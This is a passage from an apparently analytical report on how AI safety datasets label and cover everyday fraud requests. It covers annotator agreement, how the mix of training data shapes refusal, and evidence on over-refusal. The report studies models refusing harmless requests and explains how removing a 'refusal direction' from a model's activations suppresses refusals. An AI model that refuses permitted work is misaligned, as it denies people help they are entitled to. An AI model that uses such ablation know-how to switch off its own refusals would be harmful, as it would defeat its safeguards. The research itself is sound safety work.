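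Both also miss frauds that victims don't notice or don't report. The FBI's figures rely entirely on incidents that people submit, as CyberScoop points out. None of the FBI's nine most common complaint types concerns fake reviews, which victims probably seldom report because they are hard to spot. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor language models could reliably tell machine-written product reviews from real ones. Someone who visits the café because of its ten reviews loses the price of a coffee and may never learn that the reviews were fake. The IT call would also be nearly invisible in the figures, because if it leads to a theft months later, the complaint will probably describe the theft.

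Complaints are an even poorer guide to what people ask chatbots to do. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its 2025 report. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts the count at 22,364 complaints, with losses of almost $893 million. That is about 2% of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received. But victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it, as they might with a cloned voice. A scam text written by a chatbot looks like any other text, and the complaint would not record the request that produced it.

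Chat logs are in principle a better comparison because they record the requests themselves. But fraud is hard to find in them, since moderation tools like the one used for WildGuardMix's chat prompts may not be designed to detect it.

### Why neither is an ideal target

One problem with copying the mix of frauds in complaints into a training set is that complaints count victims, while a safety dataset needs to cover requests. A scammer who gets one good toll message from a chatbot can send it to a million phones. The FTC says reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of messages about overdue tolls. A dataset that followed the reports would contain a lot of toll messages, although a model trained to refuse a few dozen of them would probably refuse the rest.

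Which kinds of fraud are under-represented also depends on whether we count complaints or losses. Based on the number of complaints, a dataset should have 2.6 phishing prompts for every investment fraud prompt, but based on reported losses, it should have at least 30 investment fraud prompts for every phishing prompt.

Copying the proportions of the complaints would also reduce variety. Half the complaints in the FBI table are about phishing, so its seven types have an effective number of about 4.3, meaning they are only as varied as 4.3 equally common types. Of 1,000 prompts, 500 would concern phishing and only 15 would concern lotteries or inheritances. An even split would give each type about 143. It would match the complaints poorly, but it would probably teach a model more about the rarer frauds without making it much worse at handling phishing.

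Chat logs are also distorted, because what people ask for depends on how existing models respond. People may stop asking for phishing emails after a chatbot refuses a few times, but keep asking for fake reviews if it writes them. Someone planning a serious fraud also has a reason to hide the purpose, so a request to "rewrite this security notice in a friendlier tone" could come from a scammer or from a bank employee doing ordinary work.

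Developers also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as the bank's. These appear in logs but not in complaints, and a search of the logs that keeps only harmful-looking prompts discards many of them.

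## Do the labels agree on when helping someone deceive is harmful?

The labels agree only partly, and neither BeaverTails nor PKU-SafeRLHF includes an agreement figure for fraud alone. BeaverTails annotators agreed about four times in five on whether an answer was safe, but only about three times in five on which of two answers was less harmful. The BeaverTails instructions leave it unclear whether a fake review counts as harm.

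### How BeaverTails treats honesty

BeaverTails annotators first checked each question-answer pair against the 14 harm categories. They could label a pair safe only if it was "risk-neutral", meaning it could neither cause nor encourage any of the harms. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

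In the guide for the ranking stage, Ji and colleagues told annotators that "we do not consider Honesty!" They made exceptions for matters such as law, morality and personal safety, where honesty counts as part of safety. The misinformation category in the first stage has the same limits. For example, annotators were to mark as safe an answer that wrongly describes an election in Ukraine on 6 January 2021, because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality.

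Annotators could label a false café review either safe or unsafe. False praise for a café's coffee endangers nobody, so an annotator might treat the review like the imaginary election. But the review deceives customers, and the guide lists deception under Non-Violent Unethical Behavior, so an annotator who applied that category carefully should mark it unsafe.

The helpfulness ranking is clearer. Annotators had to ignore law and morality and, if two answers were about equally helpful, prefer the more "persuasive, specific, credible, and influential" one. If a model wrote two sets of café reviews, one bland and one full of convincing detail about a friendly waiter, the convincing set would rank higher, although it would fool more people.

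The harmlessness labels are supposed to counteract this. Training combines the two judgements in one score:

score = R − λC

Here R is the reward for helpfulness, C is a cost that is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones, and λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Suppose λ is 2, the convincing reviews have a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The reviews score 1 and the refusal scores 2, so training favours the refusal. If annotators had marked such reviews safe, with a cost of −1, the reviews would score 5, and training would favour the most convincing fake reviews the model could write.

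A mistaken "safe" label also affects the ranking, because annotators saw the first-stage labels and had to follow them unless they flagged an error. In the smaller release of BeaverTails, only one person labelled each pair.

The guide improves on Anthropic's data in one respect. Annotators had to rank a refusal with advice or an explanation above a bare refusal, so a refusal that offers to help the café owner write to real customers should rank above a plain "no".

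### How often annotators agreed

The table gives the agreement rates for the full BeaverTails dataset and a rough kappa for each, calculated with the formula used earlier for Anthropic's reviewers. The kappas assume that the rates compare two annotators at a time and that ties were rare.

| Judgement | Agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pair safe or unsafe? | 81.68% | 51% | 0.63 |
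| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |

Agreement on harmlessness is probably low partly because annotators sometimes had to choose between two bad answers. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails were harmful. If both answers contain fake reviews, the annotator has to decide which set does more damage. The guide's tie-breakers include objective evidence and a neutral stance, but these are little help in comparing reviews from invented customers.

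Agreement was worse at first, when annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single pass. The researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. One of the two main disputes was over how much an answer's correctness should affect its harmlessness. Splitting the work into two stages, with a separate question for each harm, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

Agreement between the annotators and the researchers eventually reached 88–92%, but this mainly measures how well the annotators had learned the researchers' standard. The team of about 70 annotators also had similar cultural backgrounds, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. Such a group could agree closely on how to label fake reviews even if people elsewhere would dispute the label.

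These rates are averages over every kind of harm. Agreement may well be higher than average on the bank message, which is an obvious crime, and lower on the café reviews.

### GPT-4's part in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues had found in earlier projects that people's labels varied a good deal even after extensive training, so they combined human and AI annotation for PKU-SafeRLHF. Annotators could see GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis when making their own judgements. GPT-4 also inspected 20% of the finished labels, and people checked further samples.

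Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between GPT-4 and the annotators, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. These figures are higher than those for BeaverTails but not directly comparable. The paper gives no rate for two ordinary annotators and doesn't specify which labels it compared. Annotators who had seen GPT-4's recommendation may also have simply accepted it, which would raise their rate of agreement with GPT-4. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that differences among annotators still made the harm category labels inconsistent.

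Annotators might even have dropped the café request, because the guide allowed them to withdraw questions they considered "unmarkable", including highly subjective ones such as creative writing. Ten invented reviews are arguably creative writing, and choosing between two sets is largely a matter of taste. But another part of the guide explains how to rank answers to creative writing requests, so one annotator might have withdrawn the request while another ranked the answers.

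Accuracy comes first in the helpfulness ranking, unlike in BeaverTails. But accuracy here means understanding the user's question and answering it correctly, so a review is not ranked lower for deceiving its readers.

An answer can be ranked as the less harmful of two and still be harmful. In one published record, both answers to a question about breaking into a government database explain how to do it, and both are labeled "severe". Annotators ranked the one that recommends pretexting as less harmful.

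### Audits of label errors

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the most direct audit of these datasets, used an algorithm to look for wrong labels. The algorithm compared each conversation's label with those of the most similar conversations and flagged the labels that disagreed most.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as errors |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
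| SafeRLHF (the 2023 predecessor of PKU-SafeRLHF) | 4.46% |
| Anthropic "harmless" pairs | 15.11% |
| Anthropic red-team conversations | 12.36% |

The Anthropic figures are high partly because of how the auditors converted the data. They treated the preferred answer in each pair as harmless and the other as harmful, even if both were harmful. They also gave every turn in a red-team conversation the label of the whole conversation, so an assistant's offer to help with an unspecified plan counted as harmful.

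One of the flagged BeaverTails records resembles everyday fraud. A user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant replies that this can't be done legally. The annotators marked the pair unsafe, while the algorithm suggested it was safe. If the algorithm is right, the annotators marked a refusal as unsafe. However, an annotator might have objected that the reply only rules out doing it legally.

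The percentages are rough estimates. Zhu and colleagues had people check the algorithm's work only on a separate dataset of online comments. The reviewers confirmed 415 of 1,000 flagged errors and found 189 errors among 1,000 comments the algorithm had not flagged. The method is also likely to miss consistent mistakes. If BeaverTails annotators had marked every fake review safe, the neighbouring labels would all match and the algorithm would flag none of them.

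A more recent project found wide disagreement among AI labellers. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. They accepted a label only if three language models from different companies agreed on both whether the example was safe and which harm categories applied. The models disagreed on 12,327 examples (38%), and human annotators then settled those.

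That figure overstates the disagreement about harm, because it includes cases where all three models labeled an example unsafe but assigned it to different categories. It also can't be broken down for fraud, because Mo and colleagues merged the datasets' categories into 15, none of which is specifically for fraud or financial crime.

### How the same views can produce different labels

None of these audits compares how two datasets label the same deceptive request, but the labelling rules alone can produce conflicting labels. If a model refuses to write the café reviews, BeaverTails annotators should mark the request and refusal together as safe, while the request on its own would count as harmful in WildGuardMix. A developer who merged the two datasets without noticing this difference would have contradictory labels for the same request.

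Developers also combine annotators' votes in different ways. For Aegis 2.0, which has at least three annotations per example, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses a majority vote and treats ties as unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) uses data with three labels per pair and treats a pair as unsafe if at least one label is "unsafe".

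If each of three annotators had a 40% chance of marking the café reviews unsafe, the majority rule would label the reviews unsafe about 35% of the time, and the stricter rule about 78% of the time.

Some datasets keep a separate label for doubtful cases. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a training set for guard models in which 5.51% of 811,897 examples are labeled "borderline". Aegis 2.0 has a similar label, "Needs Caution", which Ghosh and colleagues kept separate from "safe" and "unsafe" when they built a three-way label from the annotations.

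### How conflicting labels weaken training

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much a conflict matters. Suppose a share q of the labels favours refusing the café request over writing the reviews, and g is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The average loss is

loss = −q ln σ(g) − (1 − q) ln σ(−g)

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − q, so the loss is smallest when σ(g) equals q. That gives

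g = ln(q / (1 − q))

If 90% of the labels favour refusal, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 60% do, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

DPO is based on a relation between rewards and probabilities that shows how such a gap could affect the chat model. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(g/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The table assumes that β is 0.5, that the model can give only these two answers, and that it refuses 10% of the time before training.

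| Labels favouring refusal | Chance that two random labels match | Fitted gap | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.1 | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 10% |

The shares in the first column are illustrative, and the second column gives the corresponding agreement rates. BeaverTails' 60.91% agreement on harmlessness would fit either a split of about 73 to 27 on every comparison, or complete agreement on 22% of comparisons and random choices on the rest. The average doesn't show which is closer to the truth for fraud.

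With a much smaller β, the same calculation predicts that even the small gap produced by a 60% majority would make the model refuse almost every time. Ji and colleagues set the corresponding penalty to 0.02 in their training on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, real training may stop well short of the optimum, and the reward model has to estimate the gap from a limited number of labels.

That last problem is worse for rare requests. If 60% of potential labellers favour refusal but the dataset has only 20 independent comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that refusal is preferred in fewer than half of them. The reward model would then learn the wrong preference. If 90% favour refusal, the chance is close to zero. Conflicting labels are therefore most likely to mislead the reward model where the dataset also has few comparisons, as may be the case for fake reviews.

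### Harmless requests that resemble fraud

Some requests involve deception but do no harm:

- **Phishing-awareness training.** A bank's security team wants a fake phishing email to test its own staff.
- **Fiction.** A novelist wants a scene in which a con artist phones an office and poses as IT support. It deceives only a character, though someone could reuse the dialogue for the IT call.
- **A surprise party.** A woman wants a cover story to get her father to a restaurant. This deceives a real person, but for his benefit.

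The surprise party could count as harmful under the BeaverTails guide, which lists legal ways of deceiving parents and relatives as unethical behaviour. For the email and the novel, whether helping is harmful depends on the user's purpose. Annotators can consider that purpose only if the prompt mentions it, and BeaverTails prompts average fewer than 14 words.

Over-refusal datasets include some harmless requests related to fraud, such as WildJailbreak's question about the meaning of identity theft. It is less clear whether they include the three cases above. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes XSTest as a test suite for refusals triggered by a word or phrase that also has a harmful association. This could detect a model that rejects any mention of "scam", but the request for a cover story contains no such word. OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, has more than 80,000 synthetic harmless prompts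 in ten safety categories, according to *GSPR* (2025). Categories that broad could contain thousands of prompts about deception but none about phishing exercises or surprise parties.

The absence of close look-alikes matters because refusal training also affects how a model responds to the harmless parts of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the café review request, in which a user wants help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as genuine users of a product. Only the pretence is harmful, but a model trained to refuse the request may also learn to associate refusal with "create a video", "endorse my product" and even "can you help me". It could then refuse to help a café owner film real customers.

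Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request in a refusal dataset and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused fewer than 4% of the resulting harmless requests before training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

The researchers then compared training on about 22,000 general harmless instructions with training on 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful requests. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, the model refused 59% of prompts with the matched set and almost 100% with the general set. But with the matched set it also failed to refuse 8% of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 1.4% with the general set. These results cover many subjects, but they suggest that a few hundred well-matched requests, such as phishing exercises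 paired with real phishing attempts, could reduce over-refusal more than thousands of unrelated ones.

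## Does changing the mix of training examples change what a model refuses?

Yes, but most experiments show a change in how much a model refuses overall, because a model that learns to refuse one kind of harmful request tends to refuse other kinds too. In one experiment, researchers removed fraud and three other topics from a guard model's training data, and the model still detected fraud almost as well. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds or removes only fraud examples when training a chat model.

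### Removing prompts that name identity groups

As well as reading Anthropic's HH dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on it: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training, so that they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. Each model had three versions:

- The helpful-only version learned from the "helpful" pairs alone.
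- The full version learned from the whole dataset.
- The filtered version learned from the whole dataset minus every sample whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "American" or "young".

The researchers trained each version on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that look unsafe, and generated 25 answers to each prompt.

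| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpful-only / full / filtered | Unsafe prompts refused: helpful-only / full / filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 33.7% / 23.2% | 0.1% / 61.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 16.0% / 17.2% | 1.4% / 44.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 26.0% / 21.4% | 1.0% / 62.5% / 59.3% |

The "harmless" pairs account for nearly all the refusals, both correct and wrong. Filtering had a smaller effect. It reduced wrong refusals in two of the three models, but also reduced correct refusals in all three.

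In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. The full version of GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The last two words appear more often in the "helpful" part of the data. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

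The same thing could happen with fraud if "scam" appears often in the "harmless" pairs but rarely in the "helpful" ones. The audit didn't test this.

The experiment also has two weaknesses that matter for any other topic. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model fails to understand a prompt. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from the full version of GPT-2. Many of the preferred answers in the dataset are also failures to understand the prompt.

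The filtered dataset is also smaller than the full one, and it was not compared with a dataset that had lost the same number of samples at random. Random removal can itself change a model's behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) included such a control, and for one small model the success rate of an automated attack rose from 47.7% to 52.0% after random removal. Some of the 12-point fall in GPT-2's correct refusals could therefore be unrelated to identity terms.

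### Choosing examples for variety

The opposite approach is to add well-chosen examples. Less is Safer, a dataset by Li and colleagues, has 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests from TRIDENT, and half are harmless requests that look harmful.

To choose the harmful half, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable idea, such as biological weapons. They scored each feature by how much more often harmful prompts activate it than ordinary ones do:

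score = ln(pₕ / (1 − pₕ)) − ln(pₒ / (1 − pₒ))

Here pₕ is the share of prompts in a safety dataset that activate the feature, and pₒ is the share of ordinary prompts that do. A feature active in 10% of the safety prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones scores about 2.4. Any feature with a score above zero counted as related to safety.

The researchers then picked prompts one at a time, always taking the one that added the most new safety features per word. The eighth was a 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud, which activated features for legal loopholes, financial misconduct and human rights abuses. A 212-word prompt that repeatedly mentioned violent protest ranked near the bottom.

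Ranking prompts by features per word favours short ones. A one-line question about phishing would probably rank above the IT call, which is longer because it needs an invented caller and a list of details to obtain, unless those details activated new features.

For the harmless half, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote harmless prompts until a separate guard model rejected them. Gemini also checked that the rewritten prompts were still harmless and wrote helpful answers to them.

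Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 model on this dataset and on several others. In the table, "safety" (S) is 100 minus the average rate of unsafe answers, and "usefulness" (U) is 100 minus the average rate of over-refusal. F1 combines the two as 2SU / (S + U), so it is high only if both are high.

| Training data | Examples | Safety | Usefulness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
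| Harmful half only | 2,400 | 97.9 | 43.5 | 60.3 |
| Harmless half only | 2,400 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 77.0 |
| All of WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Random part of WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 82.3 | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| Random part of TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 96.9 | 52.2 | 67.8 |
| Random part of TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 64.3 |

(For the two rows with only one half, the researchers used 2,400 examples of that type to keep the size equal.)

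Less is Safer has the best F1 in the table, but it isn't the safest dataset. Random samples of TRIDENT made the model slightly safer than Less is Safer did, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Most of Less is Safer's advantage over TRIDENT therefore comes from its harmless examples, which TRIDENT lacks. WildJailbreak also has harmless examples, and Less is Safer's advantage over it is mainly in safety. The result held on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, where Less is Safer scored 87.1 and the full WildJailbreak dataset scored 79.7.

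A separate experiment gives better evidence about the effect of variety because it held the source and number of examples constant. Li and colleagues used five methods to select 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Core and trained a model on each selection. Choosing prompts by new features per word gave the lowest rate of unsafe answers on five of six tests. On disguised requests from SALAD-Bench, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for a random selection.

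One of the other four methods deliberately chose prompts that covered as few features as possible, yet it did better than random selection on three of the six tests. Feature coverage may help, but this comparison doesn't show that safety rises steadily with coverage.

These scores all combine results for many kinds of harm, so they can't show whether the model became better at refusing the bank message or only at refusing requests about weapons and violence.

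### Balancing the categories

Feature counts are hard to connect to a category such as fraud. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, sampling safety examples evenly across harm categories. They had a language model sort the examples in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset into these categories, then mixed a small number of them with 20,000 ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mix and scored its answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without any safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

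| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced across categories | Balanced, with refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balancing the examples helped a little, mostly with small samples, but the number of examples mattered far more. Going from 50 to 1,000 random examples lowered the score by 1.59, while balancing never lowered it by more than 0.16. Even at 150 examples, where balancing helped most, the confidence intervals for random and balanced selection overlapped slightly. Larger samples also made the model refuse more harmless prompts.

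Balancing a dataset across broad categories may still leave it with few examples of everyday fraud. If the researchers used the 14 categories from BeaverTails, an even split of 150 examples would put about 11 in the category that combines financial crime, property crime and theft, and those 11 could easily include no scams.

### Leaving fraud out of a guard model's training

Islam and Surdeanu tested whether their small guard model could recognise harms that were missing from its training data. They randomly selected four topics from WildGuardMix, including fraud, deleted every training example with those labels, and trained a new version of the model on the rest.

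| Topic removed | F1 with full training | F1 without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Only the copyright score fell much. The one-point fall for fraud may come from a single prompt. If each score covers only the harmful prompts with that label, the guard can miss some but can't raise a false alarm. F1 is then 2c / (c + n), where c is the number of prompts it catches and n is the total. The smallest test set that fits both fraud scores has 60 prompts, of which the guard caught 49 with full training and 48 without it. By the same calculation, the guard caught 24 of 31 copyright prompts with full training and 14 without it.

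The model got worse at handling copyright requests, probably because they resemble the other topics least. A request for the full text of a novel has little in common with a threat or a computer virus, so the remaining examples taught the model little about such requests. Fraud overlaps more with other topics. WildGuardMix kept its labels for cyberattacks, private information and unethical actions, and the first two include phishing, so the guard trained "without fraud" had still seen plans to trick people with fake emails.

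The fraud label is also broad, so a guard model could do well on a mixed set of 60 such prompts while missing every request for fake reviews. The experiment shows that a model can manage without the rows labelled as fraud when similar material remains under other labels, but it didn't test what happens when a kind of deception is missing from the training data altogether.

### Why a chat model could respond differently

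A guard model only has to recognise a harmful request, but a chat model also has to decline it, even though most of its training rewards giving people what they ask for.

Recognition of harmful prompts seems to generalise easily across categories. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers fitted it on 13 of the 14 BeaverTails categories, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every category. It separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly every time. The task was easy, though, because the harmful and harmless prompts differed a good deal. A real request for a scam message and a bank's request for a training example would be much harder to separate.

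Refusal is a further step. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, mapped the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed safe and unsafe requests. They drew one boundary between safe and unsafe requests and another between requests the model refused and those it answered. In the deeper layers the two boundaries were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the model handles recognition and refusal largely separately. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of a harmful answer as a product:

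P(harmful answer) = P(request is harmful) × P(model complies)

If a request has a 90% chance of being harmful and the model has an 80% chance of complying, multiplying the two gives a 72% chance of a harmful answer. Probes using this formula predicted harmful answers with an F1 score above 90%. The model still complied with 58% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

Removing fraud examples could therefore leave a chat model able to recognise the bank message as a scam but no longer likely to refuse the request. A guard model can't fail this way because its only task is to recognise harm.

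### Training a chat model on one kind of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of transfer in a chat model, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They began with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples, half ordinary and half about safety.

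The 500 safety examples covered many harms in the "broad" copies, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" copies. The researchers also removed examples that overlapped with harms they wanted to test later, taking anything about weapons out of the harassment set and anything about misinformation out of the illegal-acts set.

Every narrow copy became much safer, both in general and on the harm missing from its training data. Even the worst, trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The narrow copies were less safe than the broad ones, so the missing topics made a difference.

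How far the refusals spread also depended on the reasons behind them. The researchers used four sets of written principles to produce the safe answers, including one based on consequences and one based on moral duties. Models trained on these two sets prevented misinformation equally well when the training was broad, but the consequence-based model did worse when it was narrow. Two datasets with the same prompts but different principles behind their answers could therefore differ in how well they protect against a type of fraud that neither includes.

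These results make it likely that a model would refuse some frauds without seeing any in training, but they don't measure it. The illegal set probably included fraud, so the harassment set would be the better test. However, the researchers filtered that set for weapons and not for fraud, and their general safety score combines all harms.

Transfer is also partial in models that handle images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests to locate something in a picture, some involving direct harm and others involving bias. Training on direct harm alone raised refusals of biased requests to 73.4% on one test. Training on bias alone raised refusals of directly harmful requests to 78.5% on one test but only 25.6% on another, which came from a source absent from the training data.

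In the same experiments, refusal transferred less well when the form of the request changed. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions about pictures hardly ever refused harmful requests to locate something in a picture. Models that had learned to refuse the requests to locate something did refuse harmful questions, but they also refused more harmless ones. Bianchi and colleagues' results with written questions and instructions are similar, so what a model learns to refuse may depend on the form of the fraud prompts in a dataset as well as their topic.

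Training on examples from a broader source seems to help a model refuse harmful requests. Han and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a model refuse when a probe predicts a harmful answer. They trained it on refusals from SORRY-Bench, from a second benchmark, TrustLLM, or from both. The table shows how often the model still complied with harmful requests.

| Refusals used in training | Complied on SORRY-Bench | Complied on TrustLLM |
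|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 19.2% |
| TrustLLM only | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| SORRY-Bench only | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Both | 6.6% | 7.6% |

Training the add-on on either SORRY-Bench or TrustLLM helped it with requests from the other. But the add-on trained on SORRY-Bench did better than the one trained on TrustLLM, even on TrustLLM's requests. Han and colleagues attribute this to SORRY-Bench's wider range of harms. SORRY-Bench includes fraud, so this comparison can't show how the add-on would treat fraud if its training data had no fraud examples.

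Safety training sometimes helps most with harms similar to those in the training examples. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) separated "global" harms, which people recognise almost anywhere, from "local" ones, which depend on a particular culture. Training only on local harms helped most with other local harms. Fake reviews might act more like a local harm than bank scams do, since countries differ on whether fake reviews are illegal.

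### A shared direction for refusal

Refusals may spread from one kind of harm to others because a model uses much the same internal process to refuse many of them. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for prompts that call for refusal and subtract the average for harmless prompts. The result is a direction, r, that points from "answer" towards "refuse".

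Adding this direction to a prompt's activations, x, makes refusal more likely. Removing it makes refusal less likely:

adding: x′ = x + αr

removing: x′ = x − (x · r)r

Here α sets the strength of the push, r has length 1, and x · r measures how far the activations already point towards refusal. Earlier researchers concluded that a single direction controls refusal in general. If refusal depended only on this direction, training on any harm that strengthened it would also make a model refuse fraud more often.

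Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so they were related but clearly distinct.

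But adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced refusals across the groups of harmful prompts, but some refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained.

When Joad and colleagues broke the activity down into features, they found a core shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger number of specialised features. Their safety groups included help with crime, so refusals to help with scams probably use the shared core too.

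The statistical study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that models that refuse one category of harm well tend to refuse the others well. The paper concludes that refusal works mainly through a shared mechanism, though it predicts that gaps will remain for particular harms. But the correlation could also arise because developers usually train on many harms at once. A model with more safety training would then refuse more of everything, even if each harm had its own mechanism.

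None of this work tracks a shared core as it forms during training. Adding a direction to a finished model shows what can make it refuse, but not which training examples led it to refuse.

### Signals specific to fraud

Some information about particular harms remains after researchers subtract what the harms share. Park, Jeong and colleagues studied this remaining information for 11 categories in three chat models in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (September 2026). One category, "fraud and deception", covers identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting. Another, "economic harm", includes financial fraud and investment scams.

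For each category, they collected 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. A fraud pair asks how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund and how to file one's own refund correctly. The average difference in activations between the two sides gives a harm direction for the category, v. Pairs from all the categories together give a general harm direction, g. The researchers then removed the general part:

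remainder = v − (v · g)g

with g scaled to length 1. In a simplified case with two dimensions, if v is (3, 1) and g is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 1), which contains nothing of g.

They added each remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including those for economic harm and for fraud and deception, had little or no effect. The ranking was very similar in all three models.

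Some remainders also made the models refuse harmless instructions, though the pattern varied more from model to model. In general, remainders that made an instruction seem harmful also tended to cause refusals, so the one for fraud probably causes few. But in Qwen, the remainder for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points and caused refusals 1.0% of the time, while the one for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

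If so, a model refuses fraud mostly because the request activates its general representation of harm. That would help explain why refusals learned from other topics can extend to an obvious scam. It would also make the model unlikely to refuse a mild deception that does not activate that representation, as the café request might not.

Two features of the experiment could make the signal for fraud look weaker than it is. The categories "fraud and deception" and "economic harm" overlap, and together they supplied about two elevenths of the pairs behind the general direction. Subtracting that direction may therefore have removed some of what is specific to fraud. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt. If a model readily writes fake reviews, requests for them would have been left out.

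Park and colleagues also found that adding a category's remainder at one layer usually increased the general harm signal in later layers, even though the remainder contained none of that signal when it was added. This is evidence against treating general harm as the only thing that matters. Examples of a specific harm might strengthen refusal indirectly, by teaching the model which details should activate the general harm signal.

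### What a test of fraud alone would need

The nearest result for a chat model is the rise in the Economic Crime score in *Dialectics of Alignment*. But the researchers added examples in three other categories at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the extra fraud examples alone.

To isolate the effect of fraud examples, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them. OpenAI ran a similarly controlled comparison in its work on safe completions, changing only the method of safety training and keeping the model design, the amount of safety training and the rest of the later training data the same. A fraud experiment would use one method and vary the topics in the training data.

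Some fraud prompts have other labels, so researchers would have to look beyond the rows labelled "fraud" to remove them all. They would also need to train a third model with the same number of random safety examples removed, to separate the effect of removing fraud examples from the effect of having less safety data.

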